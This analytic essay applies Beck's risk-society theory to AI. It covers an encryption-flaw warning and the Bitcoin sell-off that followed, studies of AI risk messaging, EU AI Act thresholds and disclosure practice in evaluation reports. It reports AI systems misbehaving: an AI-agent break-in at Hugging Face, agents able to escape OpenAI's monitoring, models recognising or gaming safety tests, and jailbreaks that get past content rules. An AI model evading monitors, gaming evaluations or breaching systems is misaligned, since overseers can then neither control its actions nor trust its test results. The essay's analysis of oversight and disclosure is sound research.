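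Anthropic had been much more open in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and a better way to attack a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither finding affected any system in use, so publishing them did not give attackers a target. It also gave other cryptographers a reason to avoid HAWK.

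Bitcoin authorises payments using elliptic-curve cryptography, one of the older kinds. On the night of 2 December, Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that the company had received a briefing and that people should assume the problem affected anything using elliptic curves or RSA, another common method. Bitcoin had fallen by as much as 14% by the next morning, according to *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning* (Torpey, 2026). *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it fell 29%, from $61,243 on 1 December to $43,303 early on 5 December.

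Almost all of this happened before the companies' joint statement. Their reassurance lifted the price to about $44,600, according to the Chinese news report *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (凤凰网, 2026), but the gain was gone by mid-afternoon.

No public evidence shows that anyone has broken Bitcoin's cryptography, and the companies haven't said whether their findings affect it. The price could have fallen just as far if Bitcoin were secure, just as Beck's grocer lost money on clean lettuce that customers thought was contaminated. But some of the selling was reasonable, since an investor who learns that a break has become more likely should value the currency less. Standard Chartered estimated that about two million bitcoins are in wallets that would be exposed if someone learned to work out private keys from public ones. The bank also cut its year-end price forecast from $100,000 to $60,000.

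Many cryptocurrency investors trade with borrowed money, and when prices drop quickly they have to sell to cover their loans, which lowers prices further. During this fall, more than 500,000 traders faced such forced sales. From then on, people had a reason to sell that had nothing to do with mathematics, much like the depositors in Merton's bank.

The timing of the first drop strongly suggests that the news mattered, but it is harder to say how much of the loss the warning caused. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again* that Bitcoin had fallen by more than 40% since 4 September. It must therefore have lost roughly 15% or more before December, and it might have kept falling without the warning. Heavy borrowing would also have magnified other bad news.

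Sabin argues that the lack of detail made the panic worse, because prominent people filled the gap with alarming guesses. Prince suggested in a since-deleted post that the findings were worse than breaking RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance. The investor Martin Shkreli claimed that OpenAI had found a way for ordinary computers to match quantum computers on the relevant problems, which OpenAI researchers denied. Withholding the methods to contain one hazard therefore contributed to another. It still seems right, because the theft of a secret, unlike a fall in price, can't be undone. The conflicting official notices are harder to defend, because agreeing on one clear notice would not have helped attackers.

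### Whether disclosing flaws increases attacks

December's warning happened once, but researchers disclose tens of thousands of ordinary software flaws every year, so people can measure how disclosure affects attacks. The best-known study, *Before We Knew It* (2012), is now old. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș used records of files downloaded on 11 million computers to look for flaws that attackers had used before public disclosure. They found 18, which attackers had used for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

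Both sides of the argument about disclosure can cite these results. Attackers had exploited the flaws for about ten months before the public knew about them, so secrecy did not keep people safe. But publication brought in many more attackers, so knowledge of the flaws greatly increased the danger.

The size of the increase is an uncertain guide to how much danger disclosure added. Attackers were already using all 18 flaws, so the flaws aren't typical. Disclosure may also have come when attacks were becoming common enough to notice, in which case some of the rise would have happened anyway. The number of attacks also doesn't measure the amount of harm, because an attacker with a secret method tends to save it for valuable targets, while many of the later attacks hit computers whose owners had already installed the fix.

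Newer figures suggest that attackers have become much faster. Google's security company Mandiant found in *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) that the average time between the release of a fix and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. Of the 138 exploited flaws it tracked for 2023, attackers had used 97 before a fix existed. In *2024 Trends in Vulnerability Exploitation* (2025), the company VulnCheck counted 768 flaws that were first publicly reported as exploited in 2024. For nearly a quarter of them, attacks had begun on or before the day of disclosure. Both sets of figures leave out the successes of disclosure, which are the flaws that were disclosed and fixed with no known attack.

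Those successes depend on somebody producing a fix, and publicity makes that more likely. Ashish Arora and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that public disclosure made a software company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. The usual compromise is to tell the company privately and publish after a deadline of some weeks or months, which gives it time to repair the flaw and a reason to hurry.

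Anthropic and OpenAI followed the first half of that procedure by telling the government before the public, but the second half is difficult when the flaw is mathematical. No single company can issue a fix, because everyone who uses the weak method has to replace it. That takes years, and the people who have to do it need a reason to start. A public warning is probably unavoidable, so it is important that people believe it.

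In October 2026, the discovery of flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, led to fears that much of the internet would go offline. The flaws turned out to be much harder to exploit than the early warnings had suggested. Sabin worries about a "cry wolf" effect, in which fewer people act on the next warning even though it is accurate. It is too early to know whether that will happen with encryption. A website owner who rushed to update in October and then read that the danger had been overstated has some reason to wait this time, which would leave the site exposed if the new warning is accurate.

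## How the public and regulators respond to reported AI risks

How people respond to a warning also bears on two of Beck's claims: that the social effects of a risk definition do not depend on its scientific validity, and that power lies with those who define risks. Survey experiments can test parts of the first claim. The best evidence on the second is in laws, company rules and the terms on which outsiders can see company records.

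Most readers of a warning can't check it, so a convincing false warning will affect them much as a true one would. But the broader claim that a warning's effect doesn't depend on whether it is true would be wrong if people generally responded more to well-supported warnings, or stopped responding to false ones once the facts came out.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

Some critics fear that talk of AI causing human extinction, a speculative risk, distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people split between Britain and the United States in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five news headlines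 with their opening lines, all about either AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which people in the third experiment considered more likely than catastrophe.

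The paper's title claims slightly more than its results support. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, their ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It therefore looks unlikely that reading about catastrophe distracts individuals from present harms. But the critics also worry about newspapers and governments, where attention to one risk can leave less space or staff for another. The survey didn't test this, because its five headlines didn't take space away from anything else.

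The results also suggest that defining risks has limited influence on the public, because people moved a little towards what they had read but kept their own order of priorities. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for campaign groups, similarly argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more.

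### Whether the evidence makes a difference

Researchers would learn more by studying which features of a warning people respond to, and whether those features usually accompany good evidence, than by testing Beck's claim directly. A direct test would involve giving people true and false warnings that look equally credible, and the result would be obvious.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise and emotion*, showed 102 students in China fake posts from the social network Weibo. ChatGPT wrote the posts, all of them negative about AI, and the researchers varied how emotional they were and whether the fictitious writer had expert credentials. Compared with calmer posts, emotional ones raised anxiety about AI by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale when the writer seemed to have no expertise, and by about 1.0 when the writer seemed to be an expert. Yet the students also rated AI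 as more useful after the emotional posts (4.83 out of 7, against 4.52). The researchers suggest that strong negative language made the students resist the message. Describing a technology as frightening may also make it sound powerful.

A real event can persuade people when an expert's opinion does not. In July and August 2026 the consultancy Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups with American conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The first script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to argue for worrying about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The second script replaced the warnings with an account of OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports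 that this had a sizable persuasive effect and that many participants, most of whom had not heard of the break-in, were horrified.

This looks like weak evidence against Beck. The consultancy was looking for messages that work, it changed other parts of the script between rounds, and it reports impressions rather than measurements. The participants were also responding to a story a researcher told them, and an invented break-in would probably have persuaded them just as well that evening. It would have been less persuasive over the following weeks, when anyone could have asked Hugging Face whether it had happened.

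Arguments can also change people's views without any new event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe, if AI development went ahead unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, and the people who had known least about the subject tended to shift most. The audience had chosen to attend, and there was no control group. Nobody knows the correct figure, so we can't tell whether the estimates became more accurate.

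Beck's claim seems about right for first reactions. In December, traders sold Bitcoin without knowing whether the new encryption flaws affected it. The claim is less convincing over longer periods, because false claims are easier to refute and true ones tend to attract further evidence. Survey experiments can't settle this, since most measure opinions within minutes.

### Warnings that may not change behaviour

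Knowing about a danger reduces it only if people respond in a way that helps. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examined a case in which the warning was true. They had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters users and agrees with them, which they had instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable. Some participants saw no label, while the others saw a banner saying that the chatbot was an AI, that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

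The plain AI label made no detectable difference. The two more explicit labels lowered trust in the chatbot and its perceived objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, a small effect. No label detectably changed how right people thought they had been, or whether they meant to apologise or make amends.

The researchers conclude that warnings can change what people think of an AI without reducing its influence on them. The difference between these two effects is less clear than that suggests. With the strongest label, the AI's perceived objectivity fell by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were in the right fell by 0.09, but only the change in objectivity was statistically significant. The uncertainty range for the change in belief runs from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.02, so the label may have helped a little. Even a fall of 0.20 would be small, which is a poor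 result for a remedy that some legislators favour.

More specific warnings may work better. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that points out a chatbot's manipulative tactics. People who saw these disclosures rated the chatbot's good intentions at 3.51 on average, against 5.02 for people who did not, a difference of 0.84 standard deviations. The disclosures also reduced how far the chatbot shifted their beliefs. The interface probably did better than the banner largely because it showed people what this chatbot was doing, rather than warning them about something a chatbot might do, although the two experiments also differed in subject and method.

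In *Safety Nudges* (2026), people used chatbots with risk notices switched on. Afterwards, 27 of 45 participants said they had become more cautious about answers, or trusted them less, even when the notices were off. Their overall trust in chatbots had not changed. Being careful with individual answers is arguably better than losing trust in chatbots overall, but the participants were describing their own behaviour and knew what the study was about.

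An evaluation report is more like the banner than the interface, because it gives rates over thousands of tests and doesn't show which answers to doubt. It is more likely to protect users through what developers and regulators do with it than through users reading it themselves.

### Social amplification

In 1988, Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn and colleagues set out the social amplification of risk, the best-known theory of how reactions to a risk spread. They wanted to explain why some events that do little physical damage cause great public concern, while some serious hazards cause hardly any.

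In their account, information about an event passes through "stations" such as scientists, journalists, campaign groups, public agencies and friends. Each station selects some of the information, interprets it, and passes it on in a stronger or weaker form. People then change their behaviour, which has consequences such as lost sales, lawsuits or new laws. These effects can spread to other companies and technologies. For example, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 released little radiation but led to much stricter rules for the whole industry. The opposite is attenuation, in which a serious risk gets little attention. Radon gas in homes, for instance, causes many deaths from lung cancer, but most people rarely think about it.

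One AI case shows how a station can strengthen a message. In early 2026, a blog post for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, stated that fraud using deepfakes was now "a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* ran a headline about deepfake fraud "on an industrial scale", and attributed this to a "study". *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts the episode and notes that the source was only an informal blog post. The claim may well be true, but the headline gave it a scientific authority it didn't have, and readers had no easy way to notice.

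Experiments like Hoes and Gilardi's test whether a message changes one person's opinion. They do this well because, with random assignment, only the headlines should differ between the groups on average. They don't test most of the theory, including which stories editors choose, what people tell their friends, and what regulators do once voters are worried.

Counts of reported incidents cover more of the process, but they combine three factors that Abraham and colleagues separate: how often harm occurs for a given amount of use, how much people use the system, and how likely someone is to report the harm. The expected number of reports is roughly the product of the three. If use of a chatbot doubles and journalists become twice as likely to write about its failures, reports will quadruple even though the chatbot is no more dangerous per conversation.

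Self-driving cars are one of the few cases in which outsiders can separate these factors, because California requires companies testing them on public roads to report collisions and also records the miles they drive. The AI Incident Database held 75 incidents with such cars over more than ten years, covered by 565 media reports. The average delay before an incident was reported was 170 days. A study comparing the database with the official records found that statistical models based on media reports were not enough to judge the level of risk, and that experts had to interpret the data. For language models, outsiders usually have neither a mandatory record of failures nor a public count of uses.

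The word "amplification" implies that public concern exceeds some correct estimate of the risk. This makes sense for collisions per mile, where a newspaper reader's impression can be compared with the official rate, but much less sense for the chance of human extinction, which has no agreed figure.

### Who gets to define AI risks

Sociologists had applied Beck's work to digital technology before language models became widely known. In 2018, Dean Curran complained that there was too little political debate about the risks of the digital economy, including AI. By 2026 there was plenty of debate, and people were competing to define the risks.

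Beck had noted that the definition of a risk settles who is responsible and who pays. In *Social Conflicts about the Definition of Risks*, the German sociologist Lau (1992) added that it also affects which experts have authority. If the main danger of AI is criminals misusing it, the police and security specialists should deal with it, and developers can present themselves as allies. If the main danger is that the models misbehave, responsibility moves to the developers, and alignment researchers become the experts. If the main danger is unfair decisions about jobs and loans, employers and banks have to answer for them, and the relevant experts are lawyers and statisticians.

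*What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025) applies similar reasoning to countries and companies. Dong argues that American talk of existential risk from "frontier models" makes Silicon Valley both the source of danger and an essential partner in controlling it. In Dong's view, Europe stresses ethics, which suits its experience as a regulator, while China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western leadership. Dong also argues that companies favour the safety benchmarks on which they do well. Much of this is plausible, but the fact that a definition benefits someone is not evidence that it is wrong. Dong accepts this, writing that "acknowledging construction doesn't mean denying reality".

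The leading developers set and apply the danger thresholds for their own models, which isn't what the public would choose. In an experiment in seven countries, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to choose between packages of rules. On average, they preferred government authority to private authority, international rules to national ones, and safety to innovation.

Beck's claim that power lies with those who define risks leaves open whether they gain power by defining risks or can define risks because they already have power. AI developers can define the risks largely because they already have the models, the computers and the test results. A university could publish better thresholds, but no developer would have to pause because of them.

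### "Systemic risk" in European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the clearest case of dependence by classification in this field. It puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

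Suppose that one company trains a model with 0.99 × 10²⁵ calculations and another trains a very similar one with 1.01 × 10²⁵. Both models can do the same things and be misused in the same ways, but only the second company automatically has to test its model for systemic risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and meet security standards. The European Commission could raise the 10²⁵ threshold, and some models would then lose their systemic-risk status without becoming any safer.

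The order of events is also unusual, because under the Act the duty to assess a model's systemic risks applies once the model has been classed as having them. This is sensible if the classification is a way of deciding which models to examine, but it would be a mistake to read it as a finding that the model is dangerous.

Under the Act, a general rule gives models above the threshold systemic-risk status. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but it has to supply the evidence, and the Commission can reject the argument. A model below the threshold gets the status only if the Commission decides to give it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

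The hazard does not depend on where regulators set the threshold. When Scotland lowered its drink-driving limit in December 2014 from 80 to 50 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, driving with 60 milligrams became an offence overnight, although it impaired a driver no more than it had the day before. Any exact limit is partly arbitrary, but more alcohol does make driving more dangerous. The link between computing power and danger is looser, because better training methods let a newer AI model match an older one with less computing power. A computing threshold can therefore be a poor measure of danger, but that criticism assumes there is a real danger to measure.

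This reply works less well for another part of the Act, which lists "high-risk" uses such as selecting job applicants and assessing students. The harm there is often to a fundamental right, such as the right to non-discrimination, and no instrument measures that kind of harm. Courts weigh the right against other interests to decide whether an interference was justified, so what counts as a violation depends partly on law, although a rejected applicant still doesn't get the job, however the court rules.

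Restrictions can also lead to behaviour that people then class as a risk. *Generative AI as a tool and as a social actor* (Saponaro, 2026) applies Beck to chatbots and describes how rules against sexual or violent content led adults who wanted legal stories of that kind to develop jailbreaks. If the same jailbreaks can get a chatbot to help with fraud, a restriction on harmless material has given people a reason to spread a harmful tool. Saponaro doesn't show how often this happens.

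### Who holds the evidence

In the United States, it is hard to find out what the rules are. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of another model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these measures amount to licensing in practice. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not release details of how the framework works.

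This fits Beck's picture of a power game, but it fits less well with the claim that power comes from defining risks. The government's power to stop a company from offering its products came from export law, and it used that power without publicly defining the risk or stating what would have been safe enough. Because of this secrecy, outsiders cannot tell whether the officials applied a consistent standard.

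Outside investigators can partly correct this kind of imbalance if a company gives them access. For three weeks from 21 July 2026, a researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested the system that OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents for misbehaviour. Rein and Kaufman (2026) report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that the two could read the company's code and internal documents and interviewed about a dozen of its staff. They found several ways an agent could escape the monitoring. They also found that, when they started, the system did not cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards.

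The gaps in OpenAI's monitoring existed before the researchers arrived, so this is dependence for detection. It is harder to say what the outside access changed. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told METR it fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that METR has not checked this. OpenAI also says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run of its most capable models. But the company was already expanding the system when the researchers arrived, so some of these changes would have happened without them. The clearest gain is that the public now knows about the gaps from someone other than OpenAI.

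OpenAI still controlled most of the evidence. The researchers' main product was a 61-page report for OpenAI's staff, while the public got a much shorter post. In an earlier investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, three outsiders worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, and the company invited them back twice because the first data had gaps. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This assurance is useful, but readers have to take it on trust.

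Such tests don't always embarrass the company. David Rein of METR had spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's monitoring that spring, and METR (2026) reports that the flaws he found did not severely undermine the main claims in Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Without the test, outsiders would have had only the company's word for that. The same researcher worked on both companies' tests, which is less reassuring because it suggests that few people have both the skill and the companies' permission to run them.

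A Norwegian position paper, *Risk Society and AI* (2025), draws on Beck to argue that people should judge whether AI is trustworthy across a whole society, as well as system by system. This is sensible, since a behaviour that is harmless in one chatbot could matter if a billion people used chatbots that shared it. The paper also argues that open research builds public trust by showing that someone is studying and dealing with the risks.

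Openness may instead reduce trust, as it did when people learned how a chatbot was manipulating them. Sometimes that loss of trust is justified. Anyone who read about the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring had good reason to trust the July version less, and had only OpenAI's claim that the new one was better.

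## How to write an evaluation report on a risk that depends on knowledge

Suppose a testing team finds a prompt that gets past a released model's safeguards and gets the model to help with online fraud. The team has to write up the finding without knowing who will act on it. The developer might fix the safeguards, fraudsters might copy the prompt, and a later model might be trained on the report. Existing guidance is mostly about how to describe a test, and much less about what happens once people read the description.

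### What current standards require

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Under STREAM, a report should identify the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, and the scores that would show whether the model has a dangerous ability. It should also explain what would prove its conclusions wrong, predict how models will perform in the near future, and describe any notable disagreements about the results.

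STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. A report on a badly designed test can meet the standard if it gives readers enough information to see that the design was bad. The summary checklist has no item on whether the model recognised the test, or on how publication might change the risk.

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code's safety chapter as a minimum standard that may shape expectations elsewhere.

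Developers that sign the code have to give the EU's AI Office a "Safety and Security Model Report" before they put a model with systemic risk on the market. The law firm BCLP says the report details how the developer identified, analysed and reduced systemic risks. The report goes to a regulator, so it can include material that would be dangerous to publish. Signatories also have to report serious incidents, within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and within five for a serious cybersecurity breach. They also accept that evaluation continues throughout a model's life, but most system cards are written for a launch and don't reflect this.

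*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the International AI Safety Report 2026 as an overview of the existing consensus on AI risks and safety practices. The International AI Safety Report is useful background for anyone writing an evaluation report, but it surveys evidence and sets no rules for reporting. *Open Problems* excludes reporting and monitoring from its review to keep the scope manageable.

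### Identify what depends on knowledge

A report on the fraud prompt could involve all four kinds of dependence, and each calls for something different from the writer.

- The weakness existed before anybody tested for it, so finding others like it takes more testing.
- The number of people who exploit it depends on who knows the prompt, so the report needs a forecast of how readers will react.
- If the model helped only because it took the request for a test, the team needs a better test.
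- Whether the prompt counts as a "critical" jailbreak depends on the developer's definition, so the report has to state that definition.

The definition can greatly change the result. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reanalysed a test in which a language model ranked the CVs of equally qualified Black and white men. They divided the lower selection rate by the higher, so that 1 means equal treatment. A common rule of thumb counts anything below 0.8 as discrimination, and by that rule the model discriminated in about 55% of cases. With a cut-off of two-thirds, based on statistical significance, the same choices counted as discrimination in about 21% of cases.

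Wilson and colleagues combine the two results into one range and put the chance of harm between about 20% and 57%. Giving the figures separately, each with its definition, would be clearer. Readers may take a range to mean that more evidence could narrow it, but ranking more CVs wouldn't settle what counts as discrimination.

The writer has to classify the finding before publication, when its effects are still unknown. A team might judge a weakness too obscure for anyone to exploit, and be wrong because the report drew attention to it.

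### Separate ability, exposure and response

A test measures what a model can do or tends to do. The amount of harm also depends on exposure (who can use the model and with which safeguards) and on how attackers, users and the developer respond to the finding. Anthropic acknowledges in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built.

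The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) clearly separates the models' ability from their performance in public use. Both models got through "Zero Energy", a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The abstract states that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't reflect performance in public use. The result is good evidence of ability, but testers would have to repeat the exercise with the safeguards on to find out what a member of the public could do.

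A case from aviation shows the danger of leaving the surroundings out. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how business pressure caused Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem of its 737 MAX-8. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. But the MAX-8 version differed in important ways that nobody explained to the pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

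Separate estimates can also be misleading when combined. Suppose the team estimates a 1 in 10 chance each that a criminal group discovers the prompt, that monitoring misses the group, and that the fraud succeeds. Multiplying these gives 1 in 1,000, which is the correct overall chance only if the three events are independent. A group skilled enough to find the prompt is probably also better at avoiding detection and at fraud, so the real chance is probably higher. Kroll and colleagues list this kind of multiplication as one way organisations talk themselves into ignoring a risk.

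There is also much less evidence on exposure and response than on ability. According to Ziosi and colleagues, methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, and most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A report that assesses ability, exposure and response separately will therefore contain one well-supported number and two rough ones. Publishing the rough numbers is uncomfortable, but a single verdict would rely on them too, without showing them to the reader.

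### State the risk under each condition

The team now estimates how many fraud incidents the prompt will lead to in the 90 days after the team finishes its work. The expected number (the average over many similar cases) depends on what happens to the finding.

| What happens | Expected incidents in 90 days |
|---|---|
| The team withholds the finding and nobody repairs the safeguard | 4 |
| The team publishes at once | 10 |
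| The developer repairs the safeguard, then the team publishes | 2 |

If the repair takes 18 days, a rate of 4 incidents in 90 days would give 0.8 incidents before the repair. The other 1.2 would happen in the remaining 72 days, when more fraudsters know about the technique but it rarely works.

No single figure would be adequate for the report. The team's private estimate of 4 incidents is correct until somebody publishes it, and immediate publication would make it far too low. A figure of 10 would be accurate if published immediately, but readers would take it as a fact about the model, when six of the ten incidents come from publishing before the repair. A figure of 2 is accurate only if the repair works. The average of the three, about 5.3, doesn't match the outcome of any possible decision. Both 10 and 2 would be accurate if published in the right circumstances, so the team can't use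 accuracy to decide which to aim for, as the fixed-point argument showed.

The team should add a fourth figure to the table, for a repair that nobody announces. The drop from 4 incidents to 2 reflects both a repair and a publication, so without this figure a reader might think that publicity had made people safer. If the figure is 1, the repair prevents three incidents and publication afterwards causes one more. Publication may still be worthwhile, for example because it lets other developers check their own models for the same weakness, but the team should then make that case openly in the report.

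All these figures include guesses about how people will react, and nobody has good data on how many fraudsters read system cards. Wilson and colleagues recommend giving a range and judging how strong the knowledge behind it is. This would improve on common practice. In the studies of AI hiring tools that they reviewed, 21 of 28 sets of results had no estimate of variability.

For the fraud prompt, the ranges might be 2 to 7 incidents if the team withholds the finding, 6 to 25 if it publishes at once, and 1 to 5 if it publishes after the repair. These ranges support waiting for the repair rather than publishing at once. They don't show that publishing after the repair is better than withholding the finding, because those two ranges overlap too much.

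The report also needs to describe how bad a typical incident would be, since two emptied pension accounts may be worse than ten stolen gift cards. Wilson and colleagues propose an "AI Risk Report Card" with separate entries for severity, variability and strength of knowledge, although they haven't yet tested whether it helps readers. The card ends with an overall grade, which may mislead people who read nothing else. In their hiring example, moderate harm combined with high uncertainty is graded "very high risk", which these readers could easily take to mean that the harm itself was extreme.

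### Report whether the model recognised the tests

A report should give the share of tests in which the model mentioned being tested, the results of any search for signs that it recognised a test without saying so, and the rate of misbehaviour with and without signs of recognition. It should also explain whether any error probably overstates or understates the risk. The error may be small for the fraud prompt, because a real fraudster would send much the same text, but it could be large in a test of whether the model reports its own mistakes.

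Training can cause a similar problem even if the model never recognises a particular test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that when companies report results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. The report should therefore mention whether the developer trained the model on anything resembling the test.

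A low reported rate of recognition can reassure readers more than it should, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. Later models could also learn to spot tests from a detailed list of the clues that gave one away. A sensible compromise is to publish the rates and the likely direction of the error, and to share the list of clues only with other testers.

### Decide what to publish and what to withhold

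For the fraud prompt, the public needs to know that the weakness exists, which models have it, whether the developer has fixed it, and how these facts affect the expected harm. The developer and the relevant authorities need the prompt's exact wording and the transcripts. If the team has an automated method for finding more such prompts, it may have good reason to share the method only with the developer.

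McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving sensitive details out of the report and giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute. The report then includes that body's statement about them. In their sample question on modifying a pathogen, they blank out the pathogen's name and the steps of the protocol, but readers still learn how long the answer is and that the question is of about average difficulty for the test. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), several developers already share many details with selected outside organisations, but fuller public reports would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements.

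Which developers are told privately also affects the forecast. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, write that many researchers never report the flaws they find, or tell just one developer when several have the same problem. If the fraud prompt works on three companies' models and only one company repairs its safeguard, publication exposes the users of the other two. The estimate of 2 incidents would then be accurate only for the repaired model, and far too low for all three models together. Longpre and Appel propose a standard form for reporting flaws and a central body to pass each report to everyone affected.

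Readers can't check what a report withholds. A statement from an outside body helps, but readers then have to trust that body, which may depend on the developer for access. Security is also a convenient reason for leaving out something embarrassing. The writer can reduce these problems by saying what kind of information is missing, who holds it, and when someone will review the decision to withhold it. For instance, the writer has much less reason to hide a prompt once every affected developer has fixed the weakness it exploits.

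Test questions also have to stay out of training data, even when they would be harmless to publish. If the team publishes a sample question, as STREAM requires, it should stop using that question for scoring. It can also add a canary string to the report so developers can find the page and exclude it from training. This only partly works, because journalists will copy the question without the string and some developers won't look for it. Keeping the other questions private works better, but then nobody outside the team can repeat the test.

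### Measure again after publication

A forecast is useful only if someone later compares it with what happened. Before publication, the team should therefore write down what counts as an incident, who will count the incidents, and on what date.

Suppose the developer repairs the safeguard, the team publishes, and the forecast is therefore 2. If incidents happen independently, the count will often differ from 2 by chance. Four or more incidents would occur about one time in seven even if the forecast were exactly right, so a count of 4 wouldn't show that it was wrong. Six or more would occur less than 2% of the time, which would be good evidence against it.

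The count is more useful for checking whether the repair worked at all. If the repair had failed completely, the expected number of incidents would have been 0.8 in the first 18 days and another 8 in the next 72, at the rate for a published, unrepaired weakness. With 8.8 expected incidents, the chance of seeing 2 or fewer is below 1%. To detect smaller errors, the team would have to combine several cases. Across ten similar findings, the forecast total would be 20, and chance alone would almost never produce 40.

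The count doesn't test the other figures in the table, which are estimates for decisions the team didn't take. A developer with many findings could learn something about the effect of publicity by repairing each weakness immediately and then choosing at random whether to publish it straight away or a few weeks later. But nobody could responsibly test the immediate publication of unrepaired weaknesses, so the estimate of 10 will always rest on indirect evidence.

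Publication can also change how many incidents people notice. Suppose banks recognise a quarter of these frauds while the technique is secret, and three-quarters once they have read about it and searched their records. If the team withheld the finding, 4 incidents would produce 1 recorded case on average, whereas if it published after the repair, 2 incidents would produce 1.5. Recorded cases would be 50% higher even though there were half as many incidents, and a critic could cite the increase as proof that publication did harm. The team should therefore forecast recorded cases as well as actual ones.

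Public collections of incidents have this weakness. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 cases of AI agents misbehaving, taken from users' public posts and labelled by a language model. The site describes them as reports, not verified events, and rates only 121 as severe.

Standard tests that outsiders repeat on every model avoid this problem, because they don't rely on anyone noticing an incident. For example, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. Its researchers run their own tests on each new release and publish every result. By early December the tracker had 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports, along with a change log and a way to report errors. Most public data on the safety of AI models comes from the developers themselves, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic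 AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

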